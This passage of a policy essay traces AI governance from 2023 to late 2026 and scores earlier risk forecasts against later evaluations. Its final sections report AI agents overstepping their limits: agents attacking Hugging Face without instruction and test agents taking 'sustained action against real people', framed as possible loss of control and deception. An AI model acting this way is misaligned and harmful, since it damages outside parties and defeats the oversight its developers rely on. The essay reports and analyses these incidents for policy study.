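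As governments talked less about extinction, they also pulled back from action on some present harms. Officials who wanted fewer rules for AI also wanted fewer rules against discrimination. The narrower British remit left out bias, and the US Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the American law firm Pillsbury (2026).

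### What survived

Model testing outlasted the order that had encouraged it. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to submit models to the American institute, and by June 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had made similar agreements with CAISI, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The centre is still small, with about $10 million a year, an eighth of what Britain spends on its institute, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

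Several binding laws also survived. California kept SB 53, and New York passed its own frontier-model law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's rules for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which is more power than either safety institute ever had.

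Trump therefore revoked one of the cheapest binding measures of 2023, the requirement that companies report on their large models. Even if Biden had overreacted, ending this requirement saved the companies very little.

The technology trade group CCIA has a much larger estimate for state laws. It calculated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The figure also covers state AI laws in general, and legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 alone, so it does not estimate the cost of rules on catastrophic risk.

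### Why governments retreated

The change of president is enough to explain the end of Biden's order. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal it, and Trump revoked it nine days before the international safety report came out, so he cannot have been responding to the report's findings.

It does not explain why other leaders moved in the same direction. In 2024 British voters replaced a Conservative government with a Labour one that had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but no bill followed. Von der Leyen, who had quoted the extinction statement in 2023, was still in office, and in Paris she launched a €200 billion investment programme, including €20 billion for four centres for training very large models.

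Competition with China is a better explanation for this wider change. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model that rivalled o1, one of OpenAI's best, and European leaders began to back national champions. Competition also makes regulation riskier for American companies, because they may lose customers to a Chinese company if a rule delays their models. This is a reasonable argument against a licence that takes months to obtain, but not against a quarterly report, which delays nothing. Competition is also no reason to think that the models are less dangerous.

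DeepSeek gave critics of Biden's order one good argument. By outside estimates, the company used only a small fraction of the order's threshold of 10^26 operations, so a capable model could fall well below it. Lowering the threshold or replacing it with a test of what models can do could have corrected this mistake, but Trump revoked the order without doing either.

The retreat began before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, although some people blame the model for it. Trump had revoked Biden's order seven months earlier, and the Paris summit, both renamings and the Senate vote had also taken place. GPT-5 disappointed many users and encouraged those who thought AI progress was slowing, which may have made officials more confident about the December order.

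David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, came closest to saying that the warnings had been wrong. That August he wrote on X that people who feared AI had predicted a rapid take-off, in which one model would improve itself and leave the rest behind, but that the leading companies' models had turned out to be similar. This was a fair point against anyone who had expected a rapid take-off by 2025, but it did not address AI-assisted weapons or cyberattacks, which had concerned Biden's officials more.

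Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives a less flattering explanation. He thinks most officials judged AI by what it could do at the time, when it looked like another consumer app or cryptocurrency, so leaving it alone seemed sensible. He admits that good policies were hard to design because nobody knew what form AI's larger effects would take. Amodei runs a company that sells AI and benefits if officials think it is powerful, but his explanation fits what happened next. Trump's officials changed their minds when a model showed an ability they could recognise as dangerous.

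### Correction or boredom

In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs described how public interest in a problem rises and falls, in an essay called *Up and Down with Ecology*. He called the pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

1. The problem exists and experts worry about it, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that they can solve the problem quickly.
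3. People realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay.
4. Interest declines as some people become discouraged, others feel threatened and others get bored.
5. Another issue takes over, but the institutions created during the period of enthusiasm keep working, and the problem may recapture attention from time to time.

Downs thought the cycle was most likely when a problem directly hurt only a minority, others benefited from its cause, and the problem was not exciting enough to hold an audience. Extinction risk met these conditions in 2025 because it had not hurt anyone, investors were making money from AI, and chatbots had become familiar. The survival of the institutes also seems to fit his fifth stage.

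But Downs was describing the public and the press, and the main retreat of 2025 took place in national governments. Ninety-nine senators voted to let the states continue regulating AI, and state legislatures enacted 131 AI laws that year. His cycle fits the US and British governments much better than it fits California's.

The cycle also doesn't show whether a government was right to lose interest, because people can get bored with a serious problem or with a false alarm. A government correcting an error would have reason to explain why the danger was smaller than its predecessor thought, and to start by removing the measures that cost the most. Vance and Lutnick argued that regulation was harmful, and neither relied on test results showing that the models were safer than people had feared. Sacks did make a claim about the danger, but most of the retreat had already happened by then.

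Competition gave leaders a real reason to be more careful about expensive rules, so the retreat was not just a loss of interest. But it is hard to call it a correction of an earlier overreaction, because officials kept the testing, dropped the paperwork and never published a new estimate of the risk.

### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, across major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Administration officials had already been considering reviews of new models, and an early, unsigned draft of an order would have made the reviews compulsory.

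The White House invited AI executives to a May signing ceremony for a voluntary version of the order, then cancelled it. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Trump said he feared the order would weaken America's lead over China. Sacks and people in the industry had lobbied against it. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the government's access to a model before release from up to 90 days to up to 30. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that Sacks called the change "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their products.

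Accounts differ on how much the order changed. CyberScoop called the final text significantly pared back, but Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, described the May draft as nearly identical to it. Participation was voluntary under both versions, so the shorter review mattered mainly to companies that chose to cooperate.

The order, which is under 1,200 words long, has the National Security Agency and two civilian agencies build a secret test of hacking ability. A model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give officials early access, and the agencies help choose the trusted partners who see the model next. Trump's lawyers added a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises a compulsory licence. Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary system (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump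 Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*).

The White House denied on social media that it was overseeing AI models, but *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) calls the executive order this administration's most comprehensive action on AI governance. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as a turn towards evaluating advanced models before release, after earlier orders that favoured deregulation and exports.

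Trump asked for more than Biden had in one respect, because he wanted officials to examine the models themselves. Trump's officials also dealt with the main weakness of a compute threshold by testing for a dangerous ability directly. But they tested only for hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. Biden's order had created a legal duty to report to the government, which Trump's officials dropped entirely.

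Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could abuse the review by using their influence over early access against companies that had quarrelled with the administration. He had a recent example in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. His concern was the opposite of the 2023 worry about regulatory capture, which was that officials would be too friendly to the leading companies.

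### The slowdown call and the "hoax"

The September essay in which Amodei asked the industry to slow down had two main causes, as Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explains them. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July without being told to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

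- independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's;
- companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress;
- democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the call. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that companies already had strong reasons to move at a safe pace. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed warnings of existential risk as unscientific and opposed new rules, but thought that laboratories unable to contain their experiments should shut down, according to Fladgate.

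Amodei also wrote that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying them to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, governments were right to ignore the Future of Life Institute's request for a pause.

The argument works against a pause, but governments could have used the time to train evaluators and write rules on reporting incidents, both of which Amodei was still asking for in 2026. He also co-founded a company that would have had to pause, so he is not a neutral judge of whether it should have.

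Politicians responded very differently. Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, signed an order on 18 September to speed up independent oversight and prepare a "kill switch" for rogue models. He accused the federal government of an "abject failure" and wanted California's rules to become a national minimum. Von der Leyen said she would invite the laboratories to discuss how the EU could help them slow down. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress had passed safeguards.

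Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the warnings were a "hoax" and that American officials would rename AI "super intelligence". But on 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with leading AI companies. The next month CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The accord is not legally binding, but on 3 December the White House announced deadlines for it, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By the end of January 2027, a committee of each company's board would aim to review compliance. The companies also agreed to announce controls to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways".

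Trump's words and actions are hard to reconcile. He may have thought the danger was real but that admitting it would help his opponents or China, or he may have signed the accord to calm the public while asking little of the companies. Either way, the accord is weak evidence that he had come to share the companies' fears, though it does show that he thought doing nothing had become politically difficult.

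### The elections and the bills

In November Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56 per cent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and that voters passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres.

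The exit poll does not show that voters feared extinction from AI. It combined AI with data centres, so voters who opposed data centres because they use electricity, water and land would have given the same answer as those who did.

The most developed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the Biden order that Trump revoked. These developers would have to report incidents, undergo independent audits and assess the safety of their models. The commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk".

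The first version would have barred states from imposing their own new duties in some of these areas. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan might proceed without him.

State legislators care about this clause because it would decide who could respond to the next surprise. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter opposing another House proposal, which would freeze state AI laws for three years. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia said that three years was "a lifetime in AI". He was willing to let Congress handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wanted states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, replied that conflicting state rules would be hardest on smaller businesses (Keith,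 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia said he would bring back his Utah bill.

Some politicians who were active on AI in 2023 are involved again. Ted Lieu, who signed the statement on extinction, wants companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and the homeland security secretary to be able to order a shutdown in certain catastrophes. Josh Hawley, who had wanted to require a license for GPT-4, now has a bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy that would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, won a seat in the House and wants independently verified safety standards.

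Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone much further with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical* that Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in the Senate on 2 December.

One of the bill's criteria for superintelligence is the ability to speed up AI research. Companies already use models this way, so if a model had to meet only this criterion, the ban would cover systems in everyday use. That would repeat the mistake in Hawley and Blumenthal's licence for GPT-4. Other criteria, such as the ability to resist being shut down, are much narrower. The bill's reach would depend on how many criteria a model had to meet.

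In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He proposes laws on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, how fast AI can improve itself, and the overall pace of progress. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei compared this delay to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day wait and postponed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

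The table compares these measures and proposals with Biden's order.

| Measure | Status | What it covers | Could officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Binding until January 2025 | Models above 10^26 operations | No, reports only |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Voluntary | Models that do well on a secret hacking test | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Models from the companies that signed | No |
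| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Developers above 10^26 operations | Yes, in an emergency |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Superintelligence and advanced AI development | Yes, through a ban and a pause |
| Amodei's principles | Proposal | New frontier models | Yes, before release or internal use |

Casar called Amodei's principles too weak, while others saw self-interest in them. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative column in Hot Air, predicted that the evaluators would come from organisations connected to Anthropic and its founders. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argued that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the regulator who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

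These critics have a stronger case than Sacks did in 2025. Anthropic opposed licensing in 2023, but under Amodei's new principles officials could block a company from releasing a model or using it internally, which is close to a licence. Congress could reduce the danger of regulatory capture by requiring evaluators to have no financial ties to the companies they inspect. That would not help small companies that could not afford the tests, unless the law exempted them.

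### Burnham's warning

On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the House of Commons liaison committee that the world was near a "dangerous tipping point". He worried that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) reports that he said he would lead a new cabinet committee on AI and wanted the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to agree on human control, transparency, independent checks and preventing misuse. He also said that hackers had used AI tools in a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

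Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute. Its director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote that AI was now speeding up AI development. They believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They had no reliable evidence that existing safety techniques would work on much more capable systems. They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only after the acceleration had begun.

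This is the best argument so far for what Sunak did in 2023. Without the institute, Burnham would have had to rely on the companies. He spoke to Amodei and Hassabis two days before the hearing, and he could weigh what they said against advice from the government's own staff. Sunak had no such staff when he began to worry about the same danger in 2023.

The letter does not prove the danger. Staff at a body created to look for extreme risks may be inclined to find them, and the body becomes more important when ministers are alarmed. The letter's last warning, that clear evidence may come too late, is also a problem because it is difficult to refute. But de Zoete and Burnikell were open about their uncertainty, and an organisation that only wanted a larger budget would have had reason to sound more confident.

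Burnham, like Sunak, tried to sound measured. He told MPs that he did not want to be alarmist, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was less guarded. When an interviewer asked him later that week about the possibility of human extinction, he said he was "incredibly worried about it", LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction* reports.

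### Is it a second panic?

Sceptics can point to how quickly the mood changed. Burnham told the committee it was "unbelievable" how much more prominent AI had become since he took office in July. There had been vivid events, resignations, alarming interviews and an election. Kuran and Sunstein would expect an availability cascade in these conditions. Downs also accepted that a problem could regain attention, so the return of alarm does not by itself show that the retreat was a mistake.

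The charge of panic is least convincing for the June order. Checking whether a model can find flaws in a web browser doesn't require an estimate of the probability of extinction, because engineers can examine each flaw and fix it. The officials who responded had also spent more than a year opposing rules for AI, so they were unlikely to join a movement they had mocked. They then cut the review to 30 days and let companies refuse it, which people acting out of fear don't usually do.

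The charge of overreaction is stronger for the autumn, when politicians' concern shifted from hacking to AI that improves itself. The institute's letter shows that even the government's experts were highly uncertain about that danger, and some of the loudest warnings came from companies that build the systems. A ban that covered models already in use would be an overreaction even if the danger were serious, because it would stop much harmless work.

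The return weakens the claim that the retreat corrected an error. If officials had been right that the government did not need to examine powerful models, Trump would have had no reason to ask for early access in 2026. But his order does not show that all of Biden's order was justified. Trump's officials wanted to know what models could do, and under Biden's reporting duty they would have learned this only indirectly, through the companies' own tests.

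The retreat probably did limited damage, because the testing agreements continued. Biden's order would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since a developer could have filed every report on time and still lost control of its agents during a test. The government did lose a legal right to ask how companies protected their models and what their tests had found. By December 2026 it had regained some of this information through voluntary agreements, but companies could decide what to share.

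## Which side's 2023 forecasts held up

In 2025 David Sacks dismissed the warnings about AI, and in 2026 Rishi Sunak defended them. Each chose the part of the record that suited him. It is fairer to compare what people on both sides wrote in 2023, including any dates they gave, with what had happened by December 2026.

The worried side gave more dates, because officials and executives were telling politicians how soon to act. Sceptics seldom gave dates, since they had no reason to date something they didn't expect to happen. Without dates, their claims are harder to refute, and they deserve less credit when nothing happens.

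### What people forecast

The British government's forecasts are the easiest to score because officials attached odds to them. A week before the Bletchley summit, they released *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, which looked about 18 months ahead. Officials thought it unlikely (a 25 to 35 per cent chance) that AI development would slow in the period to 2025, and also unlikely that generative AI would fully automate computer hacking by then. They thought it highly unlikely (10 to 20 per cent) that open models would overtake the leading commercial ones. They were almost certain that unanticipated threats would emerge, a forecast that any surprise would confirm.

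The UK government's *Frontier AI*, the main discussion paper for the summit, made looser forecasts. Its reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, and the sceptic Arvind Narayanan, though neither endorsed the paper. Officials wrote that the AI agents of 2023 often got stuck in loops or failed at crucial steps, and that later ones might be able to carry out cyberattacks by themselves. They called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

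A third paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), sketched five scenarios for 2030. Officials wrote that they could not rule out an existential threat from future AI, but that many experts thought it highly unlikely. They reasoned that AI systems would first have to outpace safeguards, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off. Ministers held back the full scenarios, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), until April 2025. In the first scenario, developers release highly capable but unpredictable open models and serious harm follows, according to *Policymaking for frontier AI in 2030*, a commentary from the law firm Burges Salmon.

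Nobody can score these five scenarios yet, and they may still be hard to score in 2030. Officials gave no probabilities, and they designed the scenarios to differ so widely that one was bound to look partly right. The UK Government Office for Science revised them in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). It kept nearly all the uncertainties it had identified in 2023 but rewrote the evidence from scratch, and it again declined to say which scenario was most likely.

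Dario Amodei made the best-known dated forecast in his July 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), which sorted AI's dangers by when he expected them. Bias, privacy problems and misinformation were already present. In two to three years, he expected AI to become good enough at science for people to use it for large-scale destruction, above all with biology. He thought the danger from autonomous systems that people struggle to control was further off, and admitted that it might sound like science fiction.

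A six-month study by Anthropic and outside experts found that the company's models could supply some of the hard steps in causing biological harm, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from that, Amodei saw a substantial risk that within two to three years AI could "fill in all the missing pieces" if nobody put suitable safeguards in place. That window ran from July 2025 to July 2026. At the same hearing, Senator Blumenthal restated the timeline as two years, or perhaps less, and left out the condition about safeguards, as The Washington Times (2023) reported.

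The pause letter of March 2023 is much harder to score because it states its fears as questions, such as whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation, and gives no dates for them.

Sceptics claimed that language models were close to their limit, that loss of control was science fiction, and that AI would do no harm beyond the ordinary failures of software. Grady and Castro implied the third claim by comparing AI with the phonograph. Lazar and colleagues made a more testable claim, that people misusing AI would become dangerous well before rogue AI did.

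| Forecast from 2023 | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government: AI development is unlikely to slow | 2025 | Models kept improving quickly | Right |
| UK government: open models are highly unlikely to overtake the leading commercial ones | 2025 | Open models came close but stayed behind | Right |
| UK government: generative AI is unlikely to automate hacking fully | 2025 | In April 2026 a model completed a long simulated attack by itself | Right, but only just |
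| UK government: five scenarios | 2030 | Not yet due | No odds to score |
| Amodei: without safeguards, a substantial risk that AI supplies every missing step in a biological attack | July 2025 to July 2026 | In mid-2025, AI did not help novices finish the laboratory work | Not borne out after two years, unclear after three |
| Pause letter: people may lose control of civilisation | None | They have not | Cannot be scored |
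| Lazar and colleagues: people will misuse AI before AI goes rogue | None | A largely automated attack run by people in 2025, unauthorised actions by agents in 2026 | Right so far |
| Sceptics: language models are near their limit | None | Much longer tasks, better hacking | Wrong about abilities |
| Sceptics: loss of control is science fiction | None | Agents acted outside their instructions, and people stopped them | Too strong |
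| Sceptics: only ordinary software failures | None | Agents broke into outside systems during tests | Disputed |

### Progress after GPT-4

In 2023 British officials listed the main weaknesses of frontier models: they produced confident falsehoods, lost coherence over long tasks, and had little information about any particular company or project. Some experts thought such weaknesses would permanently prevent AI from doing certain kinds of work.

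AI's trouble with long tasks is the easiest of these to check. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the longest software task that a model can complete about half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. The Government Office for Science reports that this figure rose 180-fold, from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. It warns that the measure covers only software, and a model that fails half the time on a 12-hour job is no substitute for a reliable engineer. But someone who believed in 2023 that the technology had almost stopped improving would not have expected such a large increase.

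A narrower sceptical view did better. Some experts whom officials consulted in 2023 thought that enlarging existing models would eventually stop working, and that progress would then need new designs and algorithms. The leading models of 2026 do work differently, generating a chain of intermediate reasoning before they act. Sceptics can call this the new technique they said the field would need, but believers in scaling can answer that these are still large language models and take enormous computing power to train. Nobody said in 2023 what would count as a new technique, so neither side can show it was right.

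Officials were right about open models, but only narrowly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open models trailed the leading closed ones on hacking tasks by only 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and it has since measured a smaller gap. A government that relies on companies to guard a dangerous ability therefore has less than a year before others can download it.

### The biology trial

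Amodei's forecast was tested experimentally when it fell due. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial they ran from June to August 2025, almost exactly two years after his testimony. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with hardly any experience of laboratory biology. They gave 77 of them internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had internet access with every known AI tool blocked.

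The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus that researchers employ to carry genes into cells. They had no protocol and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The researchers also had the companies' safety classifiers, which screen out dangerous requests, switched off. That matters for scoring Amodei's forecast, which applied to a world without adequate safeguards.

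The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) did so. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better in smaller ways. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. After the trial, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

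Records of what participants typed suggest why the models' help was limited. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to trust it somewhat less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

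Critics of the 2023 alarm can cite this trial, but it was too small to settle much. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish. The specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The result makes a huge benefit from AI unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

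The surveyed forecasters overestimated how much AI would help, which is the error sceptics accuse the worried side of making. They also overestimated how well beginners would do without AI, so they underestimated how hard laboratory work is in general.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants did not have to buy equipment or materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. It was harder in others, because they could not study outside the sessions and had only four hours' training in using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

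AI has done better on tests that need no laboratory skill. In 2024 AISI first tested a model that outscored people with doctorates on its biology questions, and later models have scored much higher. The institute also found that non-experts using AI were almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus than those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, reports another study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Officials had complained in October 2023 that no study compared AI with an ordinary web search. By 2026 several had, and they consistently found that AI helps a beginner far more with planning an experiment than with carrying it out.

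Transformer also reports that the institute's internal studies found novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with access to AI. This is more consistent with the trial than it first seems, because more than half of the trial's internet group also managed to grow cells. The relevant measure for Amodei's forecast is how many more people succeed with AI than without it.

The developers' classifications seem to contradict the trial, but they are less definite than the Government Office for Science suggests. It says that AI systems crossed critical thresholds in 2025, and cites an Anthropic press release about systems that "substantially increase the risk of severe misuse". When Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it called the step a precaution and said it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. The beginners in the AI group could use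 Opus 4 from their first day in the laboratory, but it gave those who used it no measurable help with finishing the work.

Both judgements can be reasonable. A company has to choose its safeguards before it releases a model, when it cannot yet know how much the model helps, and underestimating that help would be far worse than overestimating it. The trial also tested only beginners. A trained biologist who lacks one piece of knowledge might gain more, because she could recognise a wrong answer and would already have the manual skills. But a precautionary classification should not count as evidence that Amodei's forecast came true.

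After two years, AI had not filled in all the missing pieces for beginners. The final year of his forecast is harder to judge, because the models of July 2026 were much more capable than those in the trial. The absence of a biological attack doesn't refute him, because he was predicting what would happen without safeguards, and companies added them.

### Hacking

On cyberattacks, by contrast, the 2023 forecasters were too cautious. Amodei told the senators only that he suspected hacking might pose risks like those in biology, and British officials put the chance of fully automated cyberattacks by 2025 at about 30%.

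The institute has tested AI models' hacking ability with increasingly difficult simulations. In spring 2026 it noted that the best models of two years earlier "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks", according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Claude Mythos Preview had by then become the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network from start to finish. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by May one model completed that attack in six out of ten attempts. In three out of ten attempts, the same model also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before.

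The institute's own forecasts also underestimated progress. In November 2025 its staff estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026 they had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is about a sixfold increase each year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. Two models were too few to show whether a new, faster trend had begun.

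On 1 December 2026 AISI announced the result of its hardest test so far in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Earlier simulations contained a route for the attacker to find, but this one had stronger defences and no deliberate weakness. The two OpenAI models took control of the target systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI staff spent five months building the test, and a model solved it the first time they used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

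Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. That price would deter very few criminals. But the test favoured the attacker. The developer's safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and some standard protections were missing. The network was small and had none of the cloud services that most companies rely on. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

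The institute nevertheless regards the result as a minimum, because a bigger budget or a human guide could improve on it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or get past a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. His own NCSC article, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), says that every organisation's risks have changed.

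The British forecast that hacking would not be fully automated by 2025 narrowly held. If the deadline was the end of the paper's 18-month period, in spring 2025, the forecast held with about a year to spare. If it was the end of 2025, the margin was about four months, and even that is arguable, because Anthropic reported late that year that attackers had used AI to run a campaign with almost no human oversight. The same report supports Lazar and colleagues, because people had used AI as a largely independent hacker several months before any agents are known to have broken into an outside company unasked. The Jakarta Post reports that attackers have also used AI against the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

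Sceptics can fairly say that hacking is an old crime and that none of this resembles extinction. But Biden's officials and Amodei both worried about automated cyberattacks in 2023, though they gave more attention to biology. Anyone who ranked the dangers by vividness would probably have put a manufactured plague ahead of a stolen password, but on the evidence so far, hacking deserved to come first.

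### Two readings of the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, one of several cases in which companies' models entered outside systems without permission. In August, the AI Security Institute disclosed an incident of its own. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that its agents "took sustained action against real people" during a hacking test, which was not part of their task.

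On one reading, these were failures of engineering and supervision. People connected software built to attack computers to real ones and did not watch it closely enough. AISI had asked for the developers' safety classifiers to be off and had deliberately given its agents internet access, as an attacker would have, so they did not have to escape from anything. The affected configuration is not on sale, and AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

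The remedies also look like ordinary safety measures that don't require a theory about machines that seek power. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it had resumed most of its work. Chemical plants and aircraft makers have improved in much the same way after accidents.

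Software also ran out of control long before language models existed. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread much faster than he had expected and disabled thousands of computers. If an unintended intrusion is enough to prove loss of control, people have faced this danger for almost 40 years and have coped with it.

On the other reading, the incidents were early and mild forms of what the worried side had predicted. The worm followed its author's instructions, which contained a mistake, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued their goal in a way that no one had written down or wanted. In 2023 British officials said loss of control would require an AI system that tends to act in ways that reduce human control and can succeed against people's countermeasures. The institute, which has seen many tests, said of its own case that it had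 never seen risks from autonomy and deception "manifest this clearly, without specific prompting, in the real-world".

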